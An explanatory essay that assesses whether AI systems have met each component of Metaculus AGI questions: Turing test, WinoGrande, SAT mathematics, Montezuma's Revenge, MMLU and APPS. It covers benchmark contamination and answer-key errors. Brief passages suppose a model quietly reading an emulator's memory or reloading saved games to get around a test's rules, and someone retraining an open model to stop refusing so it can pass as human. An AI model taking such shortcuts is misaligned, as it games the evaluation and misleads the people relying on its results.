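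Knowing too much causes a similar problem. Steve Worswick, who created Mitsuku, gave the example of a judge asking for the population of Norway. An exact answer would not seem very human. "No idea" would, but it is neither intelligent nor useful. If the objection is right, a system might fail because its developer wanted it to be honest and helpful, and the failure would not be evidence about its intelligence.

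The problem of knowing too much looks fairly easy to solve. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* suggests that additional training, or perhaps just better instructions, would be enough. Jones and Bergen used instructions alone, telling GPT-4 that it was not very knowledgeable and was bad at maths. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36% to 73% when it was given a character to play. The model was the same in both conditions, so its failure without a character clearly wasn't due to a lack of ability, which supports the objection. But the experimenters overcame that failure with a short piece of text, at least for five minutes against amateurs. Bergen's interpretation, quoted by PsyPost, is that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

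Refusals are probably harder to fix with instructions, since developers deliberately make them difficult to override. Declining a request isn't suspicious in itself, since most people couldn't explain how to make a chemical weapon either, so a machine would only have to decline the way a person would. It would have more trouble with things that people do readily and chatbots avoid, such as trading insults. However, Meta released LLaMA-3.1-405B for anyone to download, so an outside team with enough computing power could retrain it to stop refusing. Someone could therefore build an impostor even if the leading laboratories never wanted to, though perhaps not from the most capable models.

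Some defenders of the test accept that it is unfair to machines. One Manifold commenter argued that Turing knew it required much more than intelligence and intended the bias, so that if a machine passed anyway, no doubt would remain. This is a good defence of the test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, but not of including it in a bundle, where passing every component is also necessary. A machine that met every other requirement would still not resolve the question if it failed the Turing test because it would not lie about being human.

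The criteria also accept a developer's credible statement that its system could pass, which could avoid the problem. But a company that trains its models not to impersonate people has little reason to advertise how well they could do it. Forecasters therefore have to predict both when the technology will be good enough and whether anyone will use it to build a system that convincingly impersonates a person.

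## The pronoun and school mathematics tests of the weak question

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the pronoun test in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test that would be easy to mark and hard to pass by bluffing. The weak question requires a system to pass both the pronoun test and the Turing test.

In the sentence "Laura carried Helen's suitcase upstairs because she had a bad back," most readers take "she" to mean Helen without noticing that they made a choice. If "bad" becomes "strong", "she" means Laura. A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who used such a pair in his 1972 doctoral thesis. Grammatically, "she" could refer to either woman in both sentences, so a reader seems to need to know that lifting luggage is hard on the back and that people carry things for those who can't.

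*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules for a proper schema. (Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped Levesque develop the test.) The two sentences must differ by only a word or two, both must sound natural, and word association must not give the answer away. For example, a sentence breaks the last rule if it says that a racing car passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together in text.

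The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a program that ignores the word that changes would do no better on average than guessing. For example, a program that always chose the last name mentioned would be right about one sentence of each pair and wrong about the other, so it would score about 50%.

### How WinoGrande removes giveaways

Good schemas are hard to write. Davis managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 273 sentences, 37 of which turned out to be solvable by simple word association. By 2019 language models, programs that learn to predict words from large amounts of text, were scoring around 90% on variants of the collection. It was unclear whether these scores reflected common sense or giveaways in the sentences that the writers had missed.

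Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) responded with *WinoGrande*, a larger and harder set. They paid crowd workers to write pairs of sentences, each built around a word from a random how-to article to vary the topics. Three other workers checked each question, and the researchers dropped any that were ambiguous or that people could answer from the words next to the pronoun. About 53,000 of the 77,000 questions remained.

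They then used an algorithm to find patterns that people would miss:

1. They trained a language model, RoBERTa, on 6,000 of the questions and used it to convert each of the others into a list of numbers summarising the sentence.
2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of 10,000 questions, and used each one to predict the answers to the rest from those numbers alone.
3. They discarded up to 500 questions for which at least 75% of the predictions were right, since a question that such a crude method can answer probably contains a giveaway.
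4. They repeated the process until a round found fewer than 500 questions to discard.

In one discarded pair of sentences, William can climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak in one sentence and very strong in the other. The unflattering adjective goes with the unflattering description. No single word reveals the answer, but a program can learn this pattern without knowing anything about climbing.

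The filter left 12,282 questions. The majority answer of three crowd workers was right on 94.0% of the test questions. RoBERTa got 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, including many that the filter had rejected. When it trained only on questions the filter had kept, it did no better than chance.

The filter also often broke up pairs by removing one sentence and keeping the other. Kocijan and colleagues count 56% of the remaining questions as having no partner, which leaves those questions without the protection pairing gives against tricks that ignore the changed word. Kocijan and colleagues also found questions that word association still solves, and one about square tablecloths that contains its own answer. WinoGrande was much harder for the machines of 2019 than the original collection, but in some ways it is a worse set of schemas.

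### When systems passed 90%

Researchers ran the Winograd Schema Challenge as a live competition only once, in 2016. Six programs entered and the best scored 58%. Anthony, who later wrote the weak question, asked Metaculus users about further rounds in *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* and *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2018). Both questions resolved as ambiguous, presumably because the contests never took place.

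The progress came from ordinary research. A language model can attempt a schema by comparing two sentences, one ending "because Helen had a bad back" and the other "because Laura had a bad back", and choosing the one it estimates is more probable as a piece of English. An early system of this kind got about 64% of the original sentences right in 2018. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of a particular task, helped a great deal. Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5% in May 2019, and in November Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande.

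The weak question opened two months later. If its threshold had been 90% on the original collection, a system would already have met it. This suggests that the author asked for a "robust version" partly to rule out the original. The best published score on WinoGrande was still about 11 points short of 90%.

| System | Fine-tuned on such questions? | Original 273 sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
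| RoBERTa, 2019 | Yes | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3, 2020 (best results) | No | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| T5 with question-answering data, 2020 | Yes | – | 89.4% |
| Unicorn, 2021 | Yes | – | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | – | 81.6% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | No | – | 87.5% |
| People | – | 92–97% in two studies | 94.0% |

Unicorn, a version of the T5 language model, passed 90% on WinoGrande about a year after the weak question opened. Sakaguchi and colleagues had estimated that 2019 models would need over 118,000 training questions to match people. Unicorn's developers came close to human performance with the existing WinoGrande questions by using a larger model and also training it on other common-sense tests.

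Unicorn was a specialist, so its score is of little use for a question that requires one system to pass every test. General models scored lower. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 87.5% with five solved examples in the prompt. Researchers usually test on a public set of 1,267 WinoGrande questions because the answers to the official test set are secret. On that public set, GPT-4 would have needed about 32 more correct answers to pass. GPT-4's score is the highest of the recent results that *WinoWhat* (2025) lists for general models, ahead of 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B.

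A leading model from 2026 would very probably score above 90%, though this is a guess based on how much such models have improved at other tasks. A developer could also fine-tune a general model on WinoGrande's public training questions, which the resolution criteria don't forbid.

### Did GPT-3 pass?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted on X that AI had met three of the weak question's four components. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. (These are three different models, and the question wants one.)

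GPT-3's published scores don't support the claim about the Winograd test, because the model scored below 90% on both the original sentences and WinoGrande. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports results with no solved examples in the prompt, with one, and with several. The scores were 88.3%, 89.7% and 88.6% on the original sentences, and 70.2%, 73.2% and 77.7% on WinoGrande.

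How badly it failed depends on what counts as a "robust version". On the original collection, 89.7% is 245 sentences out of 273, and 246 would have been enough. RoBERTa's 90.1% was exactly 246. The standard error of a score near 90% on a test of this size is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 273) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points, so a difference of one sentence says almost nothing about which model was better. Anyone who accepts the original collection could reasonably say that GPT-3 had more or less met the standard. On WinoGrande it was more than 12 points short, which is far too much to blame on chance.

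The criteria allow a "comparable" dataset on which people score at least 90%, and people do score that high on the original collection. But the criteria name WinoGrande as the example, and researchers built WinoGrande because they doubted that high scores on the original meant much. The stricter reading is therefore better, and under it GPT-3 clearly failed and even GPT-4 fell slightly short.

### The SAT

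The mathematics section of the SAT has a maximum of 800 points, and the 75th percentile that the weak question requires was 600 in 2016. Some retellings of Mollick's post misreported this. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, credits GPT-4 with "a 75% score on the SAT". 600 happens to be 75% of 800, but neither the 75th percentile nor a score of 600 means getting 75% of the questions right.

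In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700, which was at about the 89th percentile and well above the threshold. GPT-3.5, the model before it, scored 590 and missed the threshold by ten points.

It is less clear whether GPT-4 met the component, because the system has to read the exam, including any formulas, tables and graphs, from images of the pages alone. OpenAI gave the model the questions as text, adding a picture only where a question included one. The prompt also contained solved examples from a similar exam, which "images alone" seems to exclude. OpenAI took its exams either from recent official papers or from 2022 and 2023 practice books, so the exam may not have come from the period the criteria specify, about 2015 to 2020.

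The pictures made little difference to the score. A version of GPT-4 without vision, which saw a meaningless file name in place of each picture, still scored 690. Reading whole pages is a different skill, but GPT-4 scored 100 points above the required 600, so it could have misread quite a few questions and still passed.

A later test doesn't settle the matter either. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) used an official practice test on which GPT-4o answered 47 of 54 mathematics questions correctly, or 87.04%. The practice test has the two-module format that replaced the exams of 2015 to 2020, and the paper's account of the SAT results does not establish that the model worked from page images. The paper also ranks GPT-4o slightly below GPT-4, which it credits with 87.50%. But the GPT-4 figure is a scaled score of 700 divided by 800, while the GPT-4o figure is a share of correct answers, so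 the two can't be used to rank the models.

It is therefore hard to name a first clear pass under the full condition. Developers probably have little interest in trying, since one whose model already scores 700 from text gains little by retesting it on photographs of an old exam paper. A leading model of 2026 would be very unlikely to fail such a test.

### What the models had already seen

Several researchers had warned that a program might solve Winograd schemas without common sense. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. The AI researcher Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his 2019 system.

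Kocijan and colleagues concede that they were wrong to assume a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to just because people use it to do so. Models learned enough patterns from text to get the answers right, and as of 2022 many still could not pick out the correct explanation for an answer they had given. The designers had considered requiring explanations but left them out because nobody had a clear way to mark them.

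This argument is most convincing for fine-tuned models, which may learn tricks that work only on one kind of question. It is harder to apply to GPT-3, which got over 88% of the original sentences right without such training. However, GPT-3 had seen many of them in its training data. OpenAI tried to remove test questions from that data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. A later check flagged 45% of the original sentences as possible overlaps, and a manual inspection found 132 schemas in the training data, in a different format from the test.

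Memorisation probably explains only a small part of GPT-3's score, because the score fell by 2.6% on the sentences the check had not flagged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* notes that those sentences might have been easier for some other reason, which would hide the effect of memorisation. The same check found no evidence that overlap affected the WinoGrande scores.

OpenAI found about 7% of the SAT mathematics questions in GPT-4's training data. It scored the exam with and without them and reported the lower result. This accounts for questions copied word for word, but the web also has many practice questions that differ from real ones only in their numbers, and a search for matching text would miss most of those. The weak question no longer limits how many SAT exams a system may train on, so this exposure wouldn't prevent a pass, but it makes the score weaker evidence of reasoning.

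GPT-4's results on less familiar problems are a reason to take this seriously. On the AMC 10, a multiple-choice mathematics competition for school pupils, it scored 30 out of 150, the average score from blind guessing. It scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, for older pupils, so a single test result is limited evidence. Later models are far stronger at mathematics, but in 2023 GPT-4 could beat about 89% of students on the SAT mathematics section and still do no better than guessing on the AMC 10.

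## The video game test: Montezuma's Revenge

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick counted the Atari game as the only test in the weak question that AI had not yet passed. That September, the investor Joey Krug published a video of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reaching the game's third level. Krug was unsure whether the run met the question's detailed terms, because play often paused while the model reasoned.

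*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 video game in which the player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through an Aztec temple full of traps and enemies. Joe can jump and climb ladders but can barely fight, so he has to avoid the enemies (TASVideos, *Montezuma's Revenge*). In the Atari version that AI researchers use, each level is a pyramid of 24 one-screen rooms, and Joe has to find his way from the top to the treasure at the bottom.

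### Why early learning programs scored nothing

In 2013 the AI company DeepMind set out to build a system that could master any Atari game. The system outplayed skilled humans at many of them, but according to Aeon's *Teaching an AI to beat video games still takes human imagination*, it could not score a single point on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The system used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It starts by pressing buttons more or less at random, and when it earns points it becomes more likely to repeat the actions that came before them. This works well in a game like *Breakout*, where random movements soon hit the ball. If random movements never earn points, the program can't learn which actions to repeat.

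In the first room, Joe starts on a platform near the top. He has to climb down a ladder, cross to a second ladder on the right, climb down that, cross the floor past a rolling skull, and climb a third ladder to reach a key. Then he has to carry the key back up to a door. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rewards as 100 points for the key and 300 for the door, with nothing for the steps in between. He loses a life if he has a bad fall or touches the skull.

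To see how badly random play does here, suppose that reaching the key takes 20 correct choices in a row and that a random player gets each one right a quarter of the time. The chance of success on any attempt is

(1/4)^20 ≈ 1 in 1.1 trillion.

At one attempt per second, the player would need about 35,000 years on average. The real game is more forgiving, since Joe can hesitate or step back without dying, but it is difficult in the same way. People avoid this difficulty because they recognise a key, a ladder and a skull before touching them.

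### What 100 hours allows

The system has to explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play, using "just visual inputs and standard controls". The controls are an eight-direction joystick and one button, which allow 18 possible actions (nine joystick positions, including rest, times two button states).

An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, so the budget is

100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million frames.

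Researchers usually let a program choose an action once every four frames and repeat it in between, which leaves 5.4 million decisions.

The "closely-related question" that the criterion mentions is Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), which closed in August 2018 with 90 forecasters and an estimate of June 2019. A later question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows less than 30 minutes of learning, or 108,000 frames, which is one two-hundredth of the weak question's budget. A May 2025 copy of the later question shows 61 forecasters with a median of 29 January 2026, about eight months away.

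### How much practice earlier programs needed

The first big improvement came from rewarding programs for exploring. In 2018 OpenAI researchers introduced random network distillation (RND), which gives the program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. It uses two neural networks. One has fixed random settings and turns each screen into a list of numbers, and the other learns to predict those numbers. The second network's predictions are good for screens it has seen often and poor for new ones, so its error can serve as the bonus. The program therefore gets rewards for exploring even if it has never found a key.

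In its best runs, RND visited all 24 rooms using only the screen and no human demonstrations. But it trained for about 2 billion frames, or over 9,000 hours of play, which is more than a year of continuous play. RND did this before the weak question opened in January 2020, so the unsolved part of this component was exploring every room in about one-ninetieth of that playing time.

Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber AI Labs released in 2019, got much further into the game by returning to places it had already reached. It kept an archive of these places, loaded a saved copy of the game from one of them, and explored from there, so it did not lose its progress every time Joe died. Once it had found a good route, a second stage trained a neural network to follow that route under slightly varied conditions. Some versions also used hand-written code to work out facts from the screen, such as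 Joe's position and the keys he held.

Loading a saved game is a large advantage that a player with a joystick doesn't have, so the main version of Go-Explore would probably fail the "standard controls" condition. The 2021 *Nature* paper on the method included a variant that avoided this objection by playing its way back to promising places, but training still took billions of frames.

Later research reduced the amount of practice needed. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the average human score on all 57 games in the standard Atari set in 2020, after nearly 80 billion frames. Its successor, MEME, did so in 2022 after 390 million frames, or about 1,800 hours of play, which is still 18 times the 100-hour limit. The average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* is about 4,750 points, and a program can beat that without visiting every room.

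*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested a newer kind of curiosity bonus. Programs that seek out whatever they can't predict may get stuck in front of something random, such as a television showing static. The new method instead rewards a program for getting better at predicting, which is impossible with static. It achieved "non-trivial performance" within 20 million steps of exploration, whereas RND needed 50 million. A third method, NGU, scored nothing in 50 million steps, though the researchers had to write their own version of it and stopped early because it took days to run. If each step covers the usual four frames, 20 million steps is about 370 hours, several times the play time the weak question allows. "Non-trivial performance" is also a much lower standard than exploring the whole game.

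| Method | Frames | Hours of play | What it achieved | Help beyond the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND, 2018 | About 2 billion | About 9,100 | All 24 rooms in its best runs | None |
| Go-Explore, 2019 and 2021 | Billions | Thousands or more | Went beyond the first level | Saved games in the main version; facts about Joe in some |
| MEME, 2022 | 390 million | About 1,800 | Beat the average human score | None |
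| Learning-progress bonus, 2025 | About 80 million | About 370 | Some success | None |
| Weak question | Under 21.6 million | Under 100 | Must explore all 24 rooms | None allowed |

Researchers who study fast learning have mostly worked on other games. Their usual benchmark, Atari 100k, gives a program about two hours of play on each of 26 games, and *Montezuma's Revenge* isn't one of them. Some programs beat the average human score across that set, but this is weak evidence of how they would do at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where two hours of ordinary trial and error may not earn a point.

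Other research uses only a small part of the game. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery* combined a language model with reinforcement learning, but its program only had to play the first room, where the maximum score was 400. The program was also given a description of the room as five true-or-false facts, such as whether Joe was on the left ladder and whether he had the key. A headline result on *Montezuma's Revenge* may therefore cover only one of the game's 24 rooms, and the program may not have had to work out everything from the screen itself.

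### Language models that knew what to do

Language models, by contrast, were trained on text about keys, ladders and skulls, and very probably about this game. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested how well GPT-4o could use that knowledge to play seven Atari games with rare rewards, without any practice. For each decision, the model received four recent frames, spaced out to show what was moving, and chose an action from a list.

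In *Montezuma's Revenge*, GPT-4o correctly worked out that it should get the key, but it consistently failed because it couldn't time a jump or line Joe up with a ladder. It didn't have to reach the key by chance to learn that keys were worth having, which was the stage where DeepMind's system had failed.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay that koratkar (2025) drafted in January of that year, argues that knowing what to do is enough to satisfy the Atari criterion. It claims that Operator, an OpenAI system that used a web browser, had satisfied the criterion "per its original intention". Operator was bad at seeing spatial relationships, so koratkar had another AI model write a simple platform game with objects that Operator could recognise. The game was about as complex as the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

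Operator identified the hazards and worked out how to use a grappling tool that the instructions barely explained. Then it got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving up. Koratkar told it to keep pressing the button, and it finished the game after about ten minutes in total.

This is an interesting demonstration but poor evidence that Operator met the criterion. The game was a single level, and Operator needed a person to explain the step it kept failing. Even by the essay's account, the real game's visual and motor demands seemed far beyond Operator. Those demands are most of what "just visual inputs and standard controls" refers to, so it is hard to see how a system could fail at them and still meet the criterion's intent.

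### Pauses in the Astra run

Astra's progress to the third level suggests that by September 2026 a general model could carry out its plans in the real game, at least when the game paused for it, which was the condition Krug had doubts about.

The pauses are probably the least serious problem with the run. The criterion refers to "the equivalent of" less than 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests that the author meant in-game time. Researchers run Atari games on emulators, programs that imitate the console at any speed, and the emulator normally pauses after each action until the learning program chooses the next. Disqualifying a system for pausing would also rule out nearly all the research the author could have had in mind.

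On that reading, the run is very unlikely to have exceeded the limit. A single game up to the third level should take well under an hour of game time, so Astra would have had to play a great many practice games to exceed it.

RND chooses an action in a fraction of a second, but a language model may take much longer. If it took five seconds and the game kept running, 300 frames would pass and the skull would be somewhere else. Pausing the game gives the model unlimited time to analyze the skull's position, which makes a test of timing more like a board game. A human player can't do this. The original Atari console had no pause button, so on a strict reading, pausing isn't one of the standard controls.

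But the criterion doesn't mention reaction speed, and slow reactions are a strange reason to deny that a system is generally intelligent. Pauses also limit how much a model can practice. At five seconds per decision, using the full budget of 5.4 million decisions would take 312 days, so a model this slow has to learn the game from far fewer.

### Rooms and levels

The criterion counts rooms, while Krug's video shows levels. Reaching the third level means finishing two, but a player can finish a level without visiting every room. TASVideos describes an extreme case in which a player called Calfd skips most of each temple by exploiting a bug that lets Joe climb through the air. That run used a different version of the game, and an ordinary player has to visit a good number of rooms to collect keys. Someone would still have to count the rooms in Krug's video to check whether it meets the criterion.

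Krug also described the later levels as similar in difficulty. That may depend on the version. According to TASVideos, each new pyramid on the Commodore 64 has some walls moved and more enemies, traps and dark rooms. This makes little difference here because the criterion doesn't require a second level.

If Astra did miss some rooms, that should be easy to fix. The criterion doesn't require a system to visit all 24 in one game, and researchers often count the rooms a program finds over its whole training. Anyone repeating the run could also tell the model to explore the side rooms before heading for the treasure.

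### What the model can use besides the screen

A video of the game shows what appeared on the screen, but not what else the model received. This matters because people who connect Astra to games often give it other information:

- In *Portal*, a puzzle game, it received screenshots together with the player's position, and the game paused while it thought. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* puts the cost of that run at $571.
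- In *World of Warcraft* it finished the starting area for one group of characters in 40 minutes without dying, and without seeing a single image. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* reports that it read the messages passing between the game and its server, looked up the locations of quests in the server's files, and wrote a program to plan its routes.
- In *NetHack*, a difficult dungeon game that displays everything as text, it won on its third attempt. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, explains that Astra wrote its own software for playing the game, including helper programs for the tedious parts and files that served as its memory. It also had access to the game's source code.

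All three are impressive, but none would count as playing from "just visual inputs". The same shortcuts exist on the Atari. The console's 128 bytes of working memory include Joe's coordinates and room number, and an emulator can read them at any time. It can also save the game before a hard jump and reload it afterwards, as Go-Explore did. A model that can write and run code might do either without anyone telling it to.

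To show that a run met this condition, its organiser would need to publish the software that connected the model to the game, along with a record of every input and button press. Kenny did something like this for *NetHack*, releasing all three attempts and the game server's own record of the win.

Programs that the model writes for itself are harder to judge. If Astra wrote a script that took only the screen as input and pressed only the joystick's buttons, the script would arguably be part of how the system plays, much like a jump that a person has practised until it is automatic. If Krug or anyone else had written the script, they would deserve the credit for that part of the game.

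### Whether a model can learn a game it has read about

The criterion requires the system to "learn" the game. Guides to *Montezuma's Revenge* have been on the web for decades, so Astra very probably knew something about its rooms before it started. The question's old text limited SAT exams, but the question has never limited reading about the game, only playing it.

"Learn" could mean that the system must be able to play by the end of its 100 hours, in which case a model that can play on its first attempt passes without practice. It could also mean that the system must improve through its own experience of the game. A model with fixed weights could still do that by keeping notes on what killed it, but someone would have to compare its early and later attempts to confirm that it improved.

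The second reading fits the 100-hour limit better, since the limit is on practice. A model that has memorised where every key is may have avoided the difficulty without being a fast learner. However, GPT-4o had probably read much the same guides and couldn't reach the first key. Knowing about the game therefore isn't enough to play it, and Astra must also have had better perception and control, or better tools, than GPT-4o.

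OpenAI may also have trained Astra on Atari games before releasing it. If that training included more than 100 hours of Montezuma's Revenge, the run would break the limit no matter how short it was. Only OpenAI could confirm that the training didn't exceed 100 hours.

A game that the model had never encountered would remove most of this doubt. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* argues for such a test and describes it as far beyond current systems, partly because language models lack ways to build up knowledge over long play. That article predates Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in one set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games. This makes it more believable that Astra could learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from scratch. But the weak question names a game from 1984, and no developer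 can now remove knowledge of that game from a model trained on the web.

### Whether the run should count

The case for counting it is that Astra exceeded the criterion in one respect by finishing two levels, almost certainly within the time limit on the game's own clock. It can also describe what it is doing and name the objects on the screen, as the unity clause requires, which neither RND nor Go-Explore could do. Someone who read the question in 2020 and then watched the video would probably say this was the sort of thing the author meant.

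The main argument against accepting Astra's run is that the evidence is incomplete. Reaching the third level doesn't show that Astra visited 24 rooms, and a video can't show that it relied only on the screen. A forecaster who chose a late date because the criterion was strict could fairly object if the administrators accepted the run without anyone checking that it met the criterion.

Astra can probably meet this component, or is very close to it, but Krug's video alone doesn't prove that it has. Settling the question should be far easier than staging a serious Turing test. Someone could have Astra play from screenshots alone, block access to the emulator's memory and saved games, and keep a list of the rooms it visits. A credible statement from OpenAI would also be enough.

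## The knowledge and programming tests of the strong question

The strong question's knowledge exam (MMLU) and programming exam (APPS) are collections of questions that anyone can download and a computer can mark. They ought to be the easiest parts of the bundle to settle, because they need no judges, game emulator or robot. Models have passed the required 90% on MMLU, but the best published score on the relevant part of APPS seems to be 77.5%, and few of the leading laboratories still report APPS scores.

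### How MMLU works

MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions, which students gathered from free online sources such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each. Every question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

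In the original procedure, researchers give a model up to five solved examples from the subject, followed by a new question, and count the letter from A to D with the highest probability as its answer. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. Its best subject was US foreign policy, at 69%, and its worst was college chemistry, at 26%.

Crowd workers without specialist knowledge scored 34.5%. To estimate how experts would score, Hendrycks and colleagues took the 95th-percentile score on the real exams the test questions came from, made educated guesses where they had no data, and arrived at 89.8%. The strong question's threshold may come from this figure. Even this estimate, which combines top candidates' scores from many different exams, is just short of 90%, although according to the criteria at least some humans can complete every test.

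The required mean "across all tasks" could be the share of all questions that the model gets right, which gives larger subjects more weight, or the average of the 57 subject scores. A subject with 100 questions makes up 0.7% of the first average (100 of 14,079 test questions) and 1.8% of the second (one subject of 57). Hendrycks and colleagues report the first, weighted average, but the criteria arguably fit the second better.

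### When models reached 90%

In December 2023, Google made the first well-known claim of a 90% score, for its Gemini Ultra model. To get 90.0%, the model worked through each question 32 times, and Google took the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. With five solved examples and one answer per question, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%.

The strong question forbids choosing the best of several answers on APPS but not on MMLU, so Google's method was arguably allowed. A majority vote is also fairer than it may sound, because it selects an answer before anyone checks the answer key.

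By mid-2024, models could come close to 90% on MMLU with a single answer per question. *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) gives a score of 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In June 2024, Anthropic reported 90.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which saw five solved examples and wrote out its reasoning before answering. That is probably the first score above 90% without a vote. OpenAI's o1-preview, which is built to reason before it answers, also passed 90% that September. Leading models now do so routinely, and MMLU is saturated.

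### Mistakes in the answer key

Some MMLU questions have no right answer, or have one that the answer key marks as wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject. The experts checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the key agreed. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error.

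Many errors probably arose when software extracted the questions from their sources. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became option A, and option D disappeared. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" without showing any equation. In the formal logic answer key, one formula is correct and another is wrong, although they differ only in a pair of redundant brackets.

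The 6.49% figure takes the size of each subject into account. In the sample itself, where every subject had 100 questions, more than 9% were faulty, so the smaller subjects must tend to have more errors. The choice between the two averages therefore affects how hard the component is. Suppose a system gets every sound question right and matches the key on a quarter of the faulty ones by luck. If *e* is the percentage of faulty questions, its score is

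(100 − *e*) + 0.25*e* = 100 − 0.75*e*.

The perfect answerer scores 95.1% with *e* at 6.49 and about 93% with *e* at 9, the value when all subjects count equally. The 90% threshold is therefore attainable, but to reach it a system would need to get 94.5% of the sound questions right in the first case and 96.4% in the second.

Even a perfect expert would have failed to reach the old floor of 75% in every subject, which Metaculus has since removed. Virology is the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. The key gives a wrong answer for 33% of those checked (Gema and colleagues also give this figure as 30%). A perfect virologist would lose all of those marks, so she could score no more than 67% to 70%, even if she matched the key on every other faulty question. If she had to guess on the unclear ones, she would score closer to 50%.

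So an honest system probably couldn't have met the strong question's knowledge component while the floor was in force. A sample of 100 questions leaves a few percentage points of uncertainty, and the experts didn't agree perfectly about virology, but the results of real models support the conclusion. The best models that Gema and colleagues compared scored about 60% in virology with the original answer key, and the same group scored between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone.

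To pass the floor, a model would have had to reproduce the answer key's errors, most likely because it had memorised them. Gema and colleagues see possible evidence of memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. A rule meant to exclude systems with gaps in their knowledge would therefore have favoured those that had seen the exam.

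Some of the rescored results need careful interpretation because the scores on all questions come from a public leaderboard, while the scores on sound questions come from a separate run. In human sexuality, GPT-4 drops from 91% to 43% when the faulty questions are removed. If both scores came from the same set of answers, at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty. The actual share was lower, so something else must have differed between the two runs. The virology result doesn't depend on this comparison, since the ceiling follows from the faulty answer key alone.

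### How APPS marks a program

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete. Half are for training and half for testing. The test half has three levels:

- **Introductory** (1,000 problems): tasks for someone with a year or two of experience, such as counting the vowels in a string.
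- **Interview** (3,000 problems): harder tasks of the kind that companies set for job applicants, which may involve data structures such as trees or graphs. The strong question uses this level.
- **Competition** (1,000 problems): tasks from the most advanced school and university contests.

The model reads a problem description, about 293 words long on average, and writes a Python program. The description usually includes a few sample inputs with their correct outputs. A computer runs the program on a separate list of test cases, about 21 per problem on average, and compares its outputs with the expected outputs.

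Hendrycks and colleagues report two scores. The test case average is the typical share of test cases that a program passes. Strict accuracy, which the strong question requires, counts a problem as solved only if the program passes every case. The difference can be very large. If a program had a 95% chance of passing each of 21 cases, and the cases were independent, its chance of passing all of them would be

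0.95^21 ≈ 0.34.

In reality the test cases aren't independent, because a program with a bug tends to fail several of them together. But the first results still showed a clear gap. GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021, passed 9.85% of the interview-level test cases and solved only 0.57% of the problems. A program with correct logic can also fail because it is too slow. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its Codex model, notes that this often happened with Codex.

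Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. For a top-1 score, the model submits one program per problem; for a top-5 score, it submits five and gets credit if any of them passes. On introductory problems, Codex scored 4.14% with one attempt, 9.65% with five and 25% with a thousand. Someone who needs working code usually can't try a thousand programs against a hidden list of tests, so the strong question is right to require the top-1 score.

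### The best published scores

Passing requires solving 2,700 of the 3,000 interview problems. When APPS came out, GPT-3 solved one of them, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought it might have memorised the solution or made a lucky guess. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on code and APPS problems, solved 0.70%.

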